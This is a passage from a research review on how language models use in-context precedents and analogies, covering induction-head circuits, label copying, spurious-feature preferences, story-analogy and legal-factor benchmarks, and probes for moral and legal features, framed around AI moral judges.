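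Since 2022, researchers have run removal experiments on larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, blocking the copying pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models performed at chance on artificial token sequences after all their induction heads were removed, but a model with three billion parameters stayed above chance.

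Precedents come with labels, and Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models of three to four billion parameters use them. Their prompts pair short sentences with arbitrary labels. For example, complaints might carry the label "bar" and compliments the label "foo". The model then labels a new sentence in roughly three steps:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence (complaint or compliment) into the position of the label that follows it.
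2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare that class with the classes stored at the labels, attend to the labels that match, and copy them towards the answer.

These counts come from the Qwen model, and the other two models divide the work somewhat differently. An earlier paper, *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024), describes much the same sequence in Llama 3 and Falcon models on ordinary classification datasets. It also reports that the heads merge an example with its label just as readily when the label is wrong, so this step, at least, does not filter out verdicts that don't fit their cases.

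The comparison in the third step comes down to a short formula. Suppose the prompt contains N labelled examples, n of which match the new case, and a head scores each matching example L higher than a non-matching one. Let R be the combined weight of everything else in the prompt, in units where a non-matching example weighs 1. The share of the head's attention that goes to the matching labels is then

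m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R)

With four precedents, two matches, L = 2 and R = 5 (values chosen only for illustration), the matching labels get about 68% of the attention and the other two labels about 9%. For the nurse who reports the overdose, the head copies "wrong" from the two hospital cases if the stored class is the setting, but "acceptable" from the two office cases if the stored class is the purpose. The calculation is the same in both cases.

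Gao and Gao found that the formula fits most heads at a given prompt length but overestimates the matching share in longer prompts, where extra matching examples mostly split a fixed amount of attention. A developer who adds more precedents of the same kind may therefore gain less than the formula suggests.

### What the model can match on

Gao and Gao tested classes defined by topic (animals or food), language, sentence type and sentiment. The same kinds of attention head did the retrieval each time, so the lookup is not specific to topic. But it failed completely for some features, such as the third letter of a word or a rule about digits, however many examples the prompt contained. The models did not encode these features in a form that the heads could use. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the labels by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

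A feature can guide the lookup only if the model already represents it in a usable form. Models plainly represent topic this way, but it is less clear whether they represent "the hearer can use this to stop a harm", because that is a relation between several parts of a story. In-context learning involves more than word matching, and there is some evidence that models can match on relations. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "symbolic induction heads" that contribute causally to in-context learning on relational tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from a second kind, which produce a compact representation of the task as a whole.

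Once a model has assigned an example to a class, though, many of the example's other details seem to have little effect. When Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept the label, the odds between the two labels changed by a factor of about 18. A different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by about 8%. If a judge stored "hospital" as the class of the gossip case, the details that explain the verdict might have just as little influence. But these were short sentences with one intended class each, and a precedent with a paragraph of reasons may work differently.

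Four precedents could be enough to start the lookup, since each verdict appears exactly twice in the disclosure cases. Retrieval worked about 20% of the time with one example per label, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao trace this to a signal that indicates whether any label has appeared twice. Without it, the heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label.

The words "wrong" and "acceptable" also have meanings, unlike "foo" and "bar", and a model has views about what they apply to. To measure how strongly such meanings compete with examples, Gao and Gao gave models prompts labelled "animal" and "food", and then the same prompts with the labels exchanged. Write R for the part of the model's preference that follows the examples and P for the part that follows the words' meanings, both on a logarithmic scale. (This R has nothing to do with the one in the formula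 above.) With the normal labels the two parts add up, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- normal labels: R + P = 2.87 + 2.52 = 5.39
- exchanged labels: R − P = 2.87 − 2.52 = 0.35

The examples had the stronger effect, but only slightly. In the smallest model of the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two effects cancelled out almost exactly, and in the largest that Gao and Gao tested, with eight billion, the effect of the examples was larger by 1.05. Something similar could happen when a judge reads about the overdose, with the hospital precedents favouring "wrong" and the model's own sense of the case favouring "acceptable". Nobody has shown that the trend carries over to moral verdicts. If it does, a larger model might follow misleading precedents more closely, but it might also have better moral knowledge to counteract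 them. We can't tell from the experiment with animals and food which effect would be larger.

The order of the precedents can also matter. In the Qwen model, about two dozen attention heads counteract the influence of the most recent label, and when Gao and Gao removed them, the model favoured that label. The same bias appeared in models' answers on an older task from the inverse scaling contest. The task gave models nine algebra questions with the answer 39 and then one with the answer 35, before asking one whose answer was again 39. McKenzie and colleagues report that larger models had a surprisingly strong bias towards the latest answer, though results varied between model series and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

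### The copying effect

If a model looks for similar examples, a very similar one should influence it strongly. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) called this the copying effect, in which a model's prediction leans heavily towards the label of any example that closely resembles the new input. In one case, the new input was the product review "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price," and the prompt contained a similar complaint about a player. The model answered "terrible" when that complaint was labelled "terrible" and "great" when it was labelled "great".

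Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by putting the test review itself among the examples, sometimes with the wrong label. When the label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, repeated it 74% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX repeated it 82% of the time. With ordinary examples, GPT-J got about 16% of reviews from the same collection wrong, so copying must account for most of these errors.

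Random labels also did more damage when the examples were similar to the review being classified. When the examples were chosen at random, GPT-J scored 84% with correct labels and 82% with random ones. But when Lyu and colleagues searched a large body of text for the sentences most similar to each review and gave those sentences random labels, GPT-J scored 62%, below the 73% it scored with no examples.

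This older experiment tested models far weaker than current ones on product reviews. The similar reviews resembled each other in both wording and meaning, so the experiment doesn't show which the models responded to. It still suggests a risk for a developer who automatically picks the precedents closest in wording to each new case. For the nurse with the overdose, such a search would probably return the precedent about the nurse who gossips. The verdict on that precedent is correct, but copying it to the overdose case would give the wrong answer.

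### Which feature wins when two fit?

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) directly tested which of two rules a model follows when its examples fit both. In one of their prompts, every example labeled 1 is a positive film review and every example labeled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the labels could depend on sentiment or on topic. The test items were cases where the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. The disclosure example has the same design, with "acceptable" and "wrong" as the labels instead of 1 and 0.

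Let h₁ and h₂ be two features that each assign 0 or 1 to a text. Each prompt contains sixteen examples, eight per label, and the label y of every example is y = h₁(x) = h₂(x). For all 1,200 test items, h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The model's accuracy on h₁ is the share of test items on which its answer equals h₁(x), and the rest of its answers agree with h₂. An accuracy of 50% means no preference between the two features. Si and colleagues averaged over three random sets of examples and corrected for models' tendency to favour particular labels.

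They tested two versions of GPT-3: the base model, trained only to predict text, and one that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. Both were much more likely to use sentiment than topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a word like "food". So models do not always rely on the shallower feature. This suggests that a judge might easily ignore the word "hospital" if the morally relevant feature were as familiar to it as sentiment.

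The result was different when the intended feature was a relation. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows logically from another, and the examples were arranged so that the genre of the text (government documents or fiction, say) predicted the label as well as the logical relation did. The base model's answers agreed with genre on 88% of the test items for government against fiction, and on 89% for government against telephone conversations. The instruction-tuned model's answers agreed with genre on only 29% and 40%, and some of those may be plain mistakes about logic, because any wrong answer counts as agreement with genre. Such mistakes cannot explain the base model's 88%; it had learned the topic of the text instead of the relation between the sentences.

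The task closest to morality was recognising toxic comments. The features competing with toxicity included the gender, religion, race or sexuality that a comment mentioned, its length and its use of capitals. Neither model had a clear preference. A judge with no preference is about as likely to label a comment by the group it mentions as by whether it is abusive. Si and colleagues warn against drawing broader conclusions about bias from this one setting.

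They then tried four changes to the prompt. They replaced 0 and 1 with words that name the intended feature, such as "positive" and "negative", added an instruction, added a stock explanation after each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones that separate the two features. The table gives the average starting accuracy on the intended feature and the change in percentage points. The "standard" feature is the one the dataset was built to test, and the "alternative" is the feature competing with it. The figures for the standard feature exclude sentiment, which the models already preferred.

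| | Base GPT-3, standard feature | Instruction-tuned, standard feature | Base GPT-3, alternative feature | Instruction-tuned, alternative feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Separating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

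Instructions barely helped the base model but did help the instruction-tuned one. All the changes worked best when a model had little preference between features or already favored the intended one. They often failed when the model strongly preferred a different feature, and every method had difficulty getting models to use features unrelated to meaning, such as length.

The last row matters most for precedents, because one correct counterexample should eliminate the hospital rule. In this experiment, eight of the sixteen examples contradicted the unwanted rule, yet the instruction-tuned model followed the standard feature on only about 69% of test items. Part of the shortfall must be ordinary error, but the models clearly did not treat a counterexample as a refutation. Filling the coverage gap may therefore be necessary but not enough. Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, so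 their results are also dated, and a current model may use counterexamples much better.

### How later models did on the misleading bets

Results on Hindsight Neglect, the task whose examples led larger models to judge bets by their outcomes, give some reason for optimism. Accuracy fell as size increased across three GPT-3 models, fell again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model works out the intended task from the instructions and relies less on the examples. Adding more examples improved the scores of Anthropic's models at each size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

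These results date from 2023. GPT-4 got a perfect score partly because a model that knows what expected value is can calculate the answer and ignore the examples. No formula settles whether a nurse should override a patient's wish for secrecy. Although the task asks whether somebody "made the right decision", it is about prudence with one's own money rather than morality. The closest moral counterpart would be a set of precedents in which every well-meant act happened to turn out well.

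### Can training teach a model to ignore a confound?

Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using a confound. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, showed this with photographs of birds. The model receives up to 512 labelled images and must classify a new one as a landbird or a waterbird. In 90% of the training images of each kind, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. The usual training method draws the labelled examples and the new image from the same collection, so the background helps the model classify the new image too.

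With the standard method, the model memorised the task and ignored the examples, so its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was about the same with 512 examples as with two. It was also considerably less accurate on birds against the unusual background.

Harutyunyan and colleagues addressed each fault separately. To prevent memorising, they shuffled the numbers that represent an image differently for each training sequence, so the model had to learn the task from the examples. To discourage reliance on the background, they drew the examples from the skewed collection but the questions from a balanced one, in which the background predicts nothing. The second change made little difference at first, because the image representations carried only weak information about backgrounds. When the researchers altered the representations so that the background was perfectly readable,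 the ordinary method did much worse than theirs. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that models match on features they represent well. It also suggests that a confound does more harm when it is easier to detect, and the setting of a moral case is usually very easy to detect.

On its own task, the improved model matched and sometimes beat established methods, including one designed to protect the worst-performing group. It could also learn other tasks from examples if they contained no confound, but it failed on new tasks with a new confound. It had apparently learned to ignore backgrounds but not to look for confounds in general.

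Training on many artificial tasks with different confounds helped. The resulting model did well on unseen tasks built in a similar way, but on tasks built differently it was more fragile than conventional algorithms when the confound was severe. This training also requires someone to mark the confound in the training data. A developer could mark hospitals and offices once somebody had thought of them, but moral precedents may contain confounds that nobody has noticed. The models were small, specially trained and shown only images, so the study provides little evidence about how often a general-purpose language model would fail.

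### Do models respond to moral content or to moral words?

An AI judge might better resist a misleading precedent if it had a component that responded to what is morally at stake. Researchers have reported "moral" neurons and features in language models, usually because these respond differently to moral and neutral text. But a component that responds to a prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to its moral content, the request for a judgment of conduct, or the word "morally".

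To separate them, Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote minimal pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in one small edit (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026). In one moral pair, someone comforts a crying child in one version and mocks the child in the other. Other pairs differ in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence, and a third group involves no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Liga and colleagues showed these to 14 models with one to fourteen billion parameters, with and without the word "morally". They then copied the output of individual attention heads from one version of a pair into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

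In every model, the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral also served judgments about manners and prudence. When the prompt contained "morally", their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about manners or prudence (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90). The heads do affect moral judgments. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral questions by other researchers, removing them reduced the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1–3%.

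When the word "morally" was left out, the same heads were equally involved when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question. They seem to respond to how good or bad a situation is for someone, which is only part of what a verdict requires. The overdose case involves something very bad for the patient, but the nurse is trying to prevent it. The pairs were short phrases without precedents, so they don't show whether a model would confuse a bad situation with bad conduct in a full story.

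Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a separate tool extracts from a model's internal state. The features that had seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. A developer who monitored such a feature to check that a judge was considering the ethics of a case would largely be checking whether the prompt ended with one of those words.

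After five example sentences, the models identified the standard that the annotators had assigned, such as morality or manners, 81–92% of the time. But information about the standard had little influence on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed it from one layer in the eight smaller models, the preference for the morally better version fell by only 2–11% in seven of them.

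## Can language models tell a sound analogy from a superficial likeness?

A judge that follows precedents has to compare a new case with them before it can apply their verdicts. Researchers have tested this comparison without asking for a verdict, using short stories, word pairs and lists of legal facts. None of these experiments used moral precedents, so the evidence is indirect.

In experiments on people, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) distinguished what brings an old story to mind, often surface similarity, from what makes an analogy with it sound, so the first story people recall may be a poor guide. Gilovich (1981) found that even irrelevant similarities can sway a decision, as when reminders of past wars changed people's policy advice. An AI judge with all its precedents in the prompt doesn't have to recall them, but irrelevant similarities can still sway its decision.

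### A test built from proverbs

In *ARN*, Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) gave people and language models a query story and two candidate stories, and asked which candidate was analogous to the query. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with an item whose query is about trouble at work that ends in a reward. One candidate is also about trouble at work but ends in a rejection. The other is about a breakup, and after a series of hardships the couple are about to celebrate their second anniversary. The correct answer is the breakup story.

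The stories came from an existing collection in which crowdworkers had illustrated each of 250 proverbs with ten stories. Two stories with the same proverb counted as analogous. The shared proverb (a "system mapping") stands in for what Gentner called a connected system of relations.

For surface likeness, GPT-3.5 listed five elements of each story: its characters, their relationships, their actions, their goals and the locations. Sourati and colleagues then compared the lists with SBERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. For an element c in stories n₁ and n₂, the likeness is

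sim(n₁, n₂, c) = cos(SBERT(c in n₁), SBERT(c in n₂))

where the cosine is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the result reached a threshold that the researchers had set by hand, the stories had a "surface mapping" for that element. From these two kinds of mapping they assembled the test:

- **Disanalogies** are pairs with different proverbs. A pair with at least three surface mappings is a near disanalogy (254 pairs), and a pair with fewer counts as unrelated (294 pairs).
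- **Far analogies** pair the query with the story that has the same proverb and that SBERT placed furthest from it.
- **Near analogies** did not exist in the collection, where stories with the same proverb differ on the surface by design. GPT-3.5 drafted them, and the researchers edited the drafts because the model often missed the proverb.

Each of the 548 disanalogies appears once against a near analogy and once against a far one, which makes 1,096 triples in four partitions. Two research assistants answered 30 triples from each partition and agreed with each other closely (a kappa of 0.865, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models answered without any solved examples, and guessing would get 50%:

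| | Near analogy against unrelated story | Near analogy against near disanalogy | Far analogy against unrelated story | Far analogy against near disanalogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 294 | 254 | 294 | 254 |
| People | 98.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 92.5% | 57.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.1% | 81.3% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| UnifiedQA-11B | 60.7% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 74.6% |
| SBERT alone | 84.3% | 71.5% | 12.6% | 1.0% |
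| Average of all twelve systems | 76.9% | 73.2% | 45.3% | 33.9% |

The last partition is the most decisive test because the wrong story is the one that resembles the original on the surface. GPT-4 chose this lookalike about 71% of the time, for a score of 29%. A model that simply missed the analogy would have guessed and scored about 50%, so the surface likeness drew GPT-4 to the wrong answer. When the distractor changed from an unrelated story to a lookalike, GPT-4's score fell by 28 points, while people's fell by about five, or roughly three answers out of sixty.

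SBERT was almost bound to do badly, and its 1% is unsurprising, because the researchers used it to pick the most distant analogy and the most similar distractors. This selection also made the third partition harder than its label suggests. SBERT scored only 12.6% there, so in most of those triples even the "unrelated" story was closer to the query than the analogy was, by SBERT's measure. GPT-4's 57% is therefore somewhat better than it seems, since surface similarity usually favored the wrong story.

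UnifiedQA-11B, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, beat GPT-4 by 45 points in the decisive partition. Sourati and colleagues attribute this to its training, which suited a question with two options. But it did much worse than GPT-4 on near analogies, where the right answer is easy. They also point out that a model could score very well in the decisive partition by always choosing the less similar story, without any reasoning by analogy. A high score there is therefore weak evidence of such reasoning unless the model also does well in the other three partitions.

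Sourati and colleagues got much the same results when they asked the models for the most similar story as when they asked for the best analogical match, so asking for an analogy apparently did little to change the models' choices. They also removed one kind of surface likeness at a time from the distractors, and GPT-4 improved most when shared actions were removed. The nurse who gossips about a diagnosis and the nurse who reports an overdose share an action in this sense, because both reveal a patient's secret.

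GPT-4 sometimes described the right message in its explanation and then picked the wrong story. In other cases it stated a message that fitted the story it had chosen but not the query, or it matched the keywords of the two stories and missed the point of the query. A developer who reads a judge's explanation would catch the last two faults more easily than the first.

Solved examples helped only a little. With up to six of them, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained close to ten points on far analogies but lost much of their accuracy on near ones. GPT-4 gained slightly on far analogies and lost slightly on near ones. Even with examples, the best model was only about halfway between chance and human accuracy.

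### Newer models on the same stories

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the same stories in a different format. They dropped the ungrammatical stories and kept 872. They gave each model a query story and twenty candidates in random order, and asked it to score each candidate from 0 to 10 for how closely it paralleled the query. The candidates included near and far analogies, lookalikes and unrelated stories.

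The results for narrative analogies were:

| | Mean average precision | Analogy ranked above a non-analogy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |

Mean average precision is 1 when every analogous story ranks above every other candidate. The second column, which is easier to read, shows how often the model ranks an analogous candidate above a non-analogous one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

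GPT-4 averaged 68% over the four original partitions, so the newer models have probably improved a great deal, though ranking twenty stories and choosing between two are different tasks. But McGovern and colleagues do not report separate results for near and far analogies. The two large models still put about one pair in nine in the wrong order, and these errors could be spread evenly or fall mostly on far analogies and lookalikes. The models could therefore average 89% and still be seriously weak at the one comparison that exposes surface matching.

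Small models have improved less. Khojasteh and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the original choice between two stories, after breaking each story into short phrases that describe its events. On far analogies, the two models scored between 41% and 52%, at or below chance. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen scored 52% on both near and far analogies, which is about chance. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 79% on near analogies but lowered it to 42% on far ones. Qwen had started to use some information about the stories, but much of it was evidently superficial. Reasoning hardly changed Llama's scores.

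This gap between large and small models matters in practice because a developer who needs thousands of training labels has a reason to use a small, cheap judge, and as of 2026 the clear evidence of the fault comes from small models.

### Do models encode the relation and then fail to use it?

A wrong answer could mean that a model never worked out the relation between the events in a story, or that it did but didn't use it. To distinguish these cases, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, without changing the model. If the probe can pick out the analogous story when the model answers wrongly, the model's internal state contained the information needed to identify it.

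McGovern and colleagues found no such unused knowledge for stories. Their best probe on Llama 3 reached a mean average precision of 0.35, the same as the models' answers. Their paper's title refers to a different task, finding rhetorical parallels within Augustine's Latin sermons. On that task, a probe scored 0.93, while the one-billion-parameter model's answers scored 0.18. But parallel phrases in a sermon tend to be close together, and a measure that used only the distance between them scored 0.98. The probe may have relied on little more than position, so the sermons are weak evidence that models hold unused knowledge about analogies.

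Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, got a more encouraging result with a different set of stories. Each of their 360 items has a source story, an analogous story that shares few nouns with it, and a distractor that shares many. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B distinguished the analogous pairs from the distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30.

In this set, analogous pairs share few nouns and distractor pairs share many, so a probe could score well just by labelling pairs with few shared nouns as analogous. This is the same problem as the hospital rule, but in the researchers' test instead of the judge's precedents. Accuracy rose gradually through the layers, which would be unexpected if the probe only counted repeated words, but the design can't rule out that it used a subtler measure of shared vocabulary.

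Their second measure is more convincing. At each layer, they paired every word-piece in the source story with the most similar one in the other story, and counted the pairs in which each was the other's best match. With m and n word-pieces in the two stories, the score is

M = mutual best matches / min(m, n)

In one example, "water" in a story about a house matched "air" in a story about lungs, and "house" matched "lungs". When the model answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, even though the analogous story shared no nouns with it. When the model answered wrongly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers. The failures therefore look like surface matching in the model's layers as well as in its answers. But this is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues did not alter the alignment to see whether the answer changed.

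They did intervene on a simpler task, with prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer without the first pair. When the model got an analogy wrong, its internal state still represented the individual items well, but the relation between them ("author of") was much harder to find there.

Lee and colleagues then tried two repairs. First they replaced the opening pair with another pair that had the same relation and had worked before, which corrected 32–38% of the errors, depending on the model. For the errors that remained, they copied the model's internal state at the second item ("Jane Austen") into the position of the word "as", which passes information on to the second half. This corrected another 26–38% of what was left. Together:

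- Llama-2-13B: 1 − (1 − 0.323)(1 − 0.259) ≈ 50%
- Qwen2.5-14B: 1 − (1 − 0.356)(1 − 0.305) ≈ 55%
- Gemma-7B: 1 − (1 − 0.384)(1 − 0.381) ≈ 62%

Models therefore fail in both ways. Some errors go away when the first pair expresses the relation more clearly, and others only when researchers move the information to where the model needs it. The second figure is probably too high, since Lee and colleagues report the combination of layers that worked best. People seem to differ from models, since earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite found that people mainly struggle to find the relation and can then apply it fairly easily.

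If the same held for moral cases, a judge could correctly identify the reason behind a precedent and still not apply it to the next case. But the reason for a verdict is more complicated than "author of", because it links several parts of a story rather than two names. Nobody has repeated the repairs on a relation that complicated.

### A shared proverb is not a shared moral reason

The story tests treat two cases as alike when they have the same overall message. That is a reasonable criterion for analogy in general but a poor one for moral analogy. Suppose one nurse tells the night doctor about an overdose, and another warns everyone in the waiting room about a patient's infection that none of them could catch. Both stories illustrate "better safe than sorry", but the first nurse told the one person who could help, while the second revealed a patient's condition without protecting anyone.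 The proverb test would count the stories as analogous, and a judge that agreed would clear the second nurse because the first had acted rightly.

A writer could also easily attach different proverbs to cases that are acceptable for the same reason, such as the clerk who passes on a message about a planned assault and the nurse who reports the overdose. Many proverbs in the collection, like "There's no accounting for tastes", have no particular bearing on whether anyone acted wrongly.

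Moral cases may be harder than the story tests because the differences that matter can be smaller. Two stories with different proverbs usually differ in how events unfold or end, but a moral verdict can depend on a single fact, such as who heard the secret, while the rest of the plot stays the same. However, models are trained on a great deal of text about consent and confidentiality, so they may detect missing consent more readily than a change of proverb. The story scores can't show which effect is larger, but they do establish that similarity in topic and action can push a model's accuracy below chance even when the model is prompted to look for something deeper, and there is no obvious reason why moral stories would be exempt.

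### Comparing cases by legal factors

Legal factors are closer to moral reasons than proverbs are, because each one favours a side. Zhang and colleagues used them to test whether models can tell an important difference between two cases from a trivial one. Each problem gave the model a precedent and a new case about trade secrets, with four factors apiece, and the two harder tasks added a diagram of the broader concerns that the factors support. A program applied the formal rules to work out the right answer. There were 253 problems for each of three tasks:

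1. List all the distinctions between the two cases.
2. Take one distinction and decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether an opponent could downplay it.
3. Find all the significant distinctions, which one can emphasise but not downplay.

For the first and third tasks, the answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right.

| | List distinctions | Assess one distinction | Find all significant distinctions |
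|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

All the models could spot the differences but couldn't reliably tell which ones mattered. Scores collapse in the last column partly because a model that must assess several distinctions has several chances to go wrong. If it gets each one right with probability p, independently, it gets all k right with probability pᵏ. Qwen's 78.7% would fall to about 38% with four distinctions and 30% with five, and its actual score, 34%, is between the two.

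This explanation does not fully account for GPT-5's result. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one independently with 92.1% accuracy, it would get all eight right about 52% of the time (0.921⁸), more than twice its actual score. The third task may have used harder problems than the second, since the researchers generated the problems for each task separately, or GPT-5 may have handled the whole comparison less reliably than its separate parts. In one problem that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail, gpt-oss-120b missed a factor in the precedent that supported the same issue through a different concern, so it wrongly classified a trivial difference as significant.

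The researchers describe a consistent pattern in which models reasoned longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it was wrong, 45% more than the 3,081 it used when it was right. But their own figures show that on both of the harder tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned slightly longer when it was right. The pattern also doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, since hard problems would produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Qwen3 got 78.7% on the second task with reasoning and only 30% without it. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better score, though. On the third task, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 each used more than 15,000 tokens per problem, and they had the lowest and the highest scores of the reasoning models.

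The perfect scores in the first column are the least reassuring result for moral judging, because the models did not have to find the factors in a story themselves. The low scores in the last column may exaggerate the problem. Finding a path through a diagram of strong and weak links is partly a matter of keeping track of the links, and Zhang and colleagues report no score for lawyers on the same task. A model could do this badly and still immediately recognize that saving a patient's life is importantly different from gossiping.

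Tests with real court documents are more realistic, but they don't always isolate surface likeness. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) includes a task in which models judge whether candidate precedents are relevant to the facts of a Korean case, and many of the thirteen models did poorly. But the wrong candidates were unrelated cases, so the errors don't show that surface likeness misled the models.

### Where are legal factors represented?

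Before a judge can compare factors, it has to recognise them in a story. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 trade-secret factors inside three small models with about two to eight billion parameters. They had language models write and check 6,992 short passages that each express a factor, and 901 that express none. The passages varied in industry, type of information and style. A person who checked 220 of them without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217.

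Probes detected every factor in every model almost perfectly, with best AUCs between 0.998 and 1. The AUC is the chance that a passage with the factor scores higher than a passage without it. The researchers also tested single features of the kind that Liga and colleagues examined. One well-chosen feature reached an AUC of at least 0.86 on every factor. Five such features together averaged nearly 0.99, compared with 0.53–0.58 for five random features.

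But a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in each passage, without access to a model, also did almost perfectly. Zhang and Ashley say that their result does not separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. For example, "no access controls" is a sign that a company failed to protect its secret, but the phrase also tends to appear in passages about such failures.

One detail suggests that wording or topic may account for part of it. Two of the factors concern reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by taking it apart. One applies if a competitor *could* have learned the secret this way, and the other applies if the competitor actually did, which is a different fact in law. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single one for both factors, so it seems to respond to the subject of reverse engineering more than to the legal distinction.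 A similar feature in an AI moral judge might respond to any mention of consent, whether the patient had given it or only could have.

Zhang and Ashley propose testing models on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording close, for example by saying that someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. They also suggest suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's output changes. They have run neither experiment, so it is still unknown whether the models use these signals when they compare cases.

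## Do irrelevant details and loaded words change AI moral verdicts?

Researchers have often asked language models for moral judgments without giving them any precedents. These experiments can't directly show surface matching, but they show whether a model detects the facts that matter and whether its verdict depends on irrelevant details even before it sees a precedent.

Suppose a man can't father a child, and his own father offers to donate sperm so that he and his partner can have one. A team from Google DeepMind and several universities, led by the philosopher Julia Haas, proposed this kind of donation as a test case in *Nature* in February 2026, according to OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press report. A description of the donation, like a description of incest, mentions close relatives and conception together. But the main reasons against incest don't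 apply. Nobody has sex with a relative, and the father and his son's partner are not related, so the child doesn't run the genetic risks of inbreeding. The family may have other worries, such as what to tell a child who is genetically the son's half-sibling, but a model that condemns the donation as incest has probably reacted to the words.

*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which a model overlooks a detail that matters. In one scenario, an infertile couple wants sperm from the wife's brother. If they use the wife's own eggs, the child's genetic parents will be brother and sister. One of the best-performing models missed this problem and encouraged the couple. Encouragement might have been reasonable if they had asked the husband's brother, which would change only one word of the request. The model may have treated the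 request as an ordinary family donation, but one bad answer isn't enough to establish that.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas's team calls this general difficulty the facsimile problem. Unusual cases make it easier to tell because they are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

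### Can models find the facts that matter?

Two studies by overlapping teams seem to give opposite answers. In the earlier one, *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of each moral case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of these five tasks.

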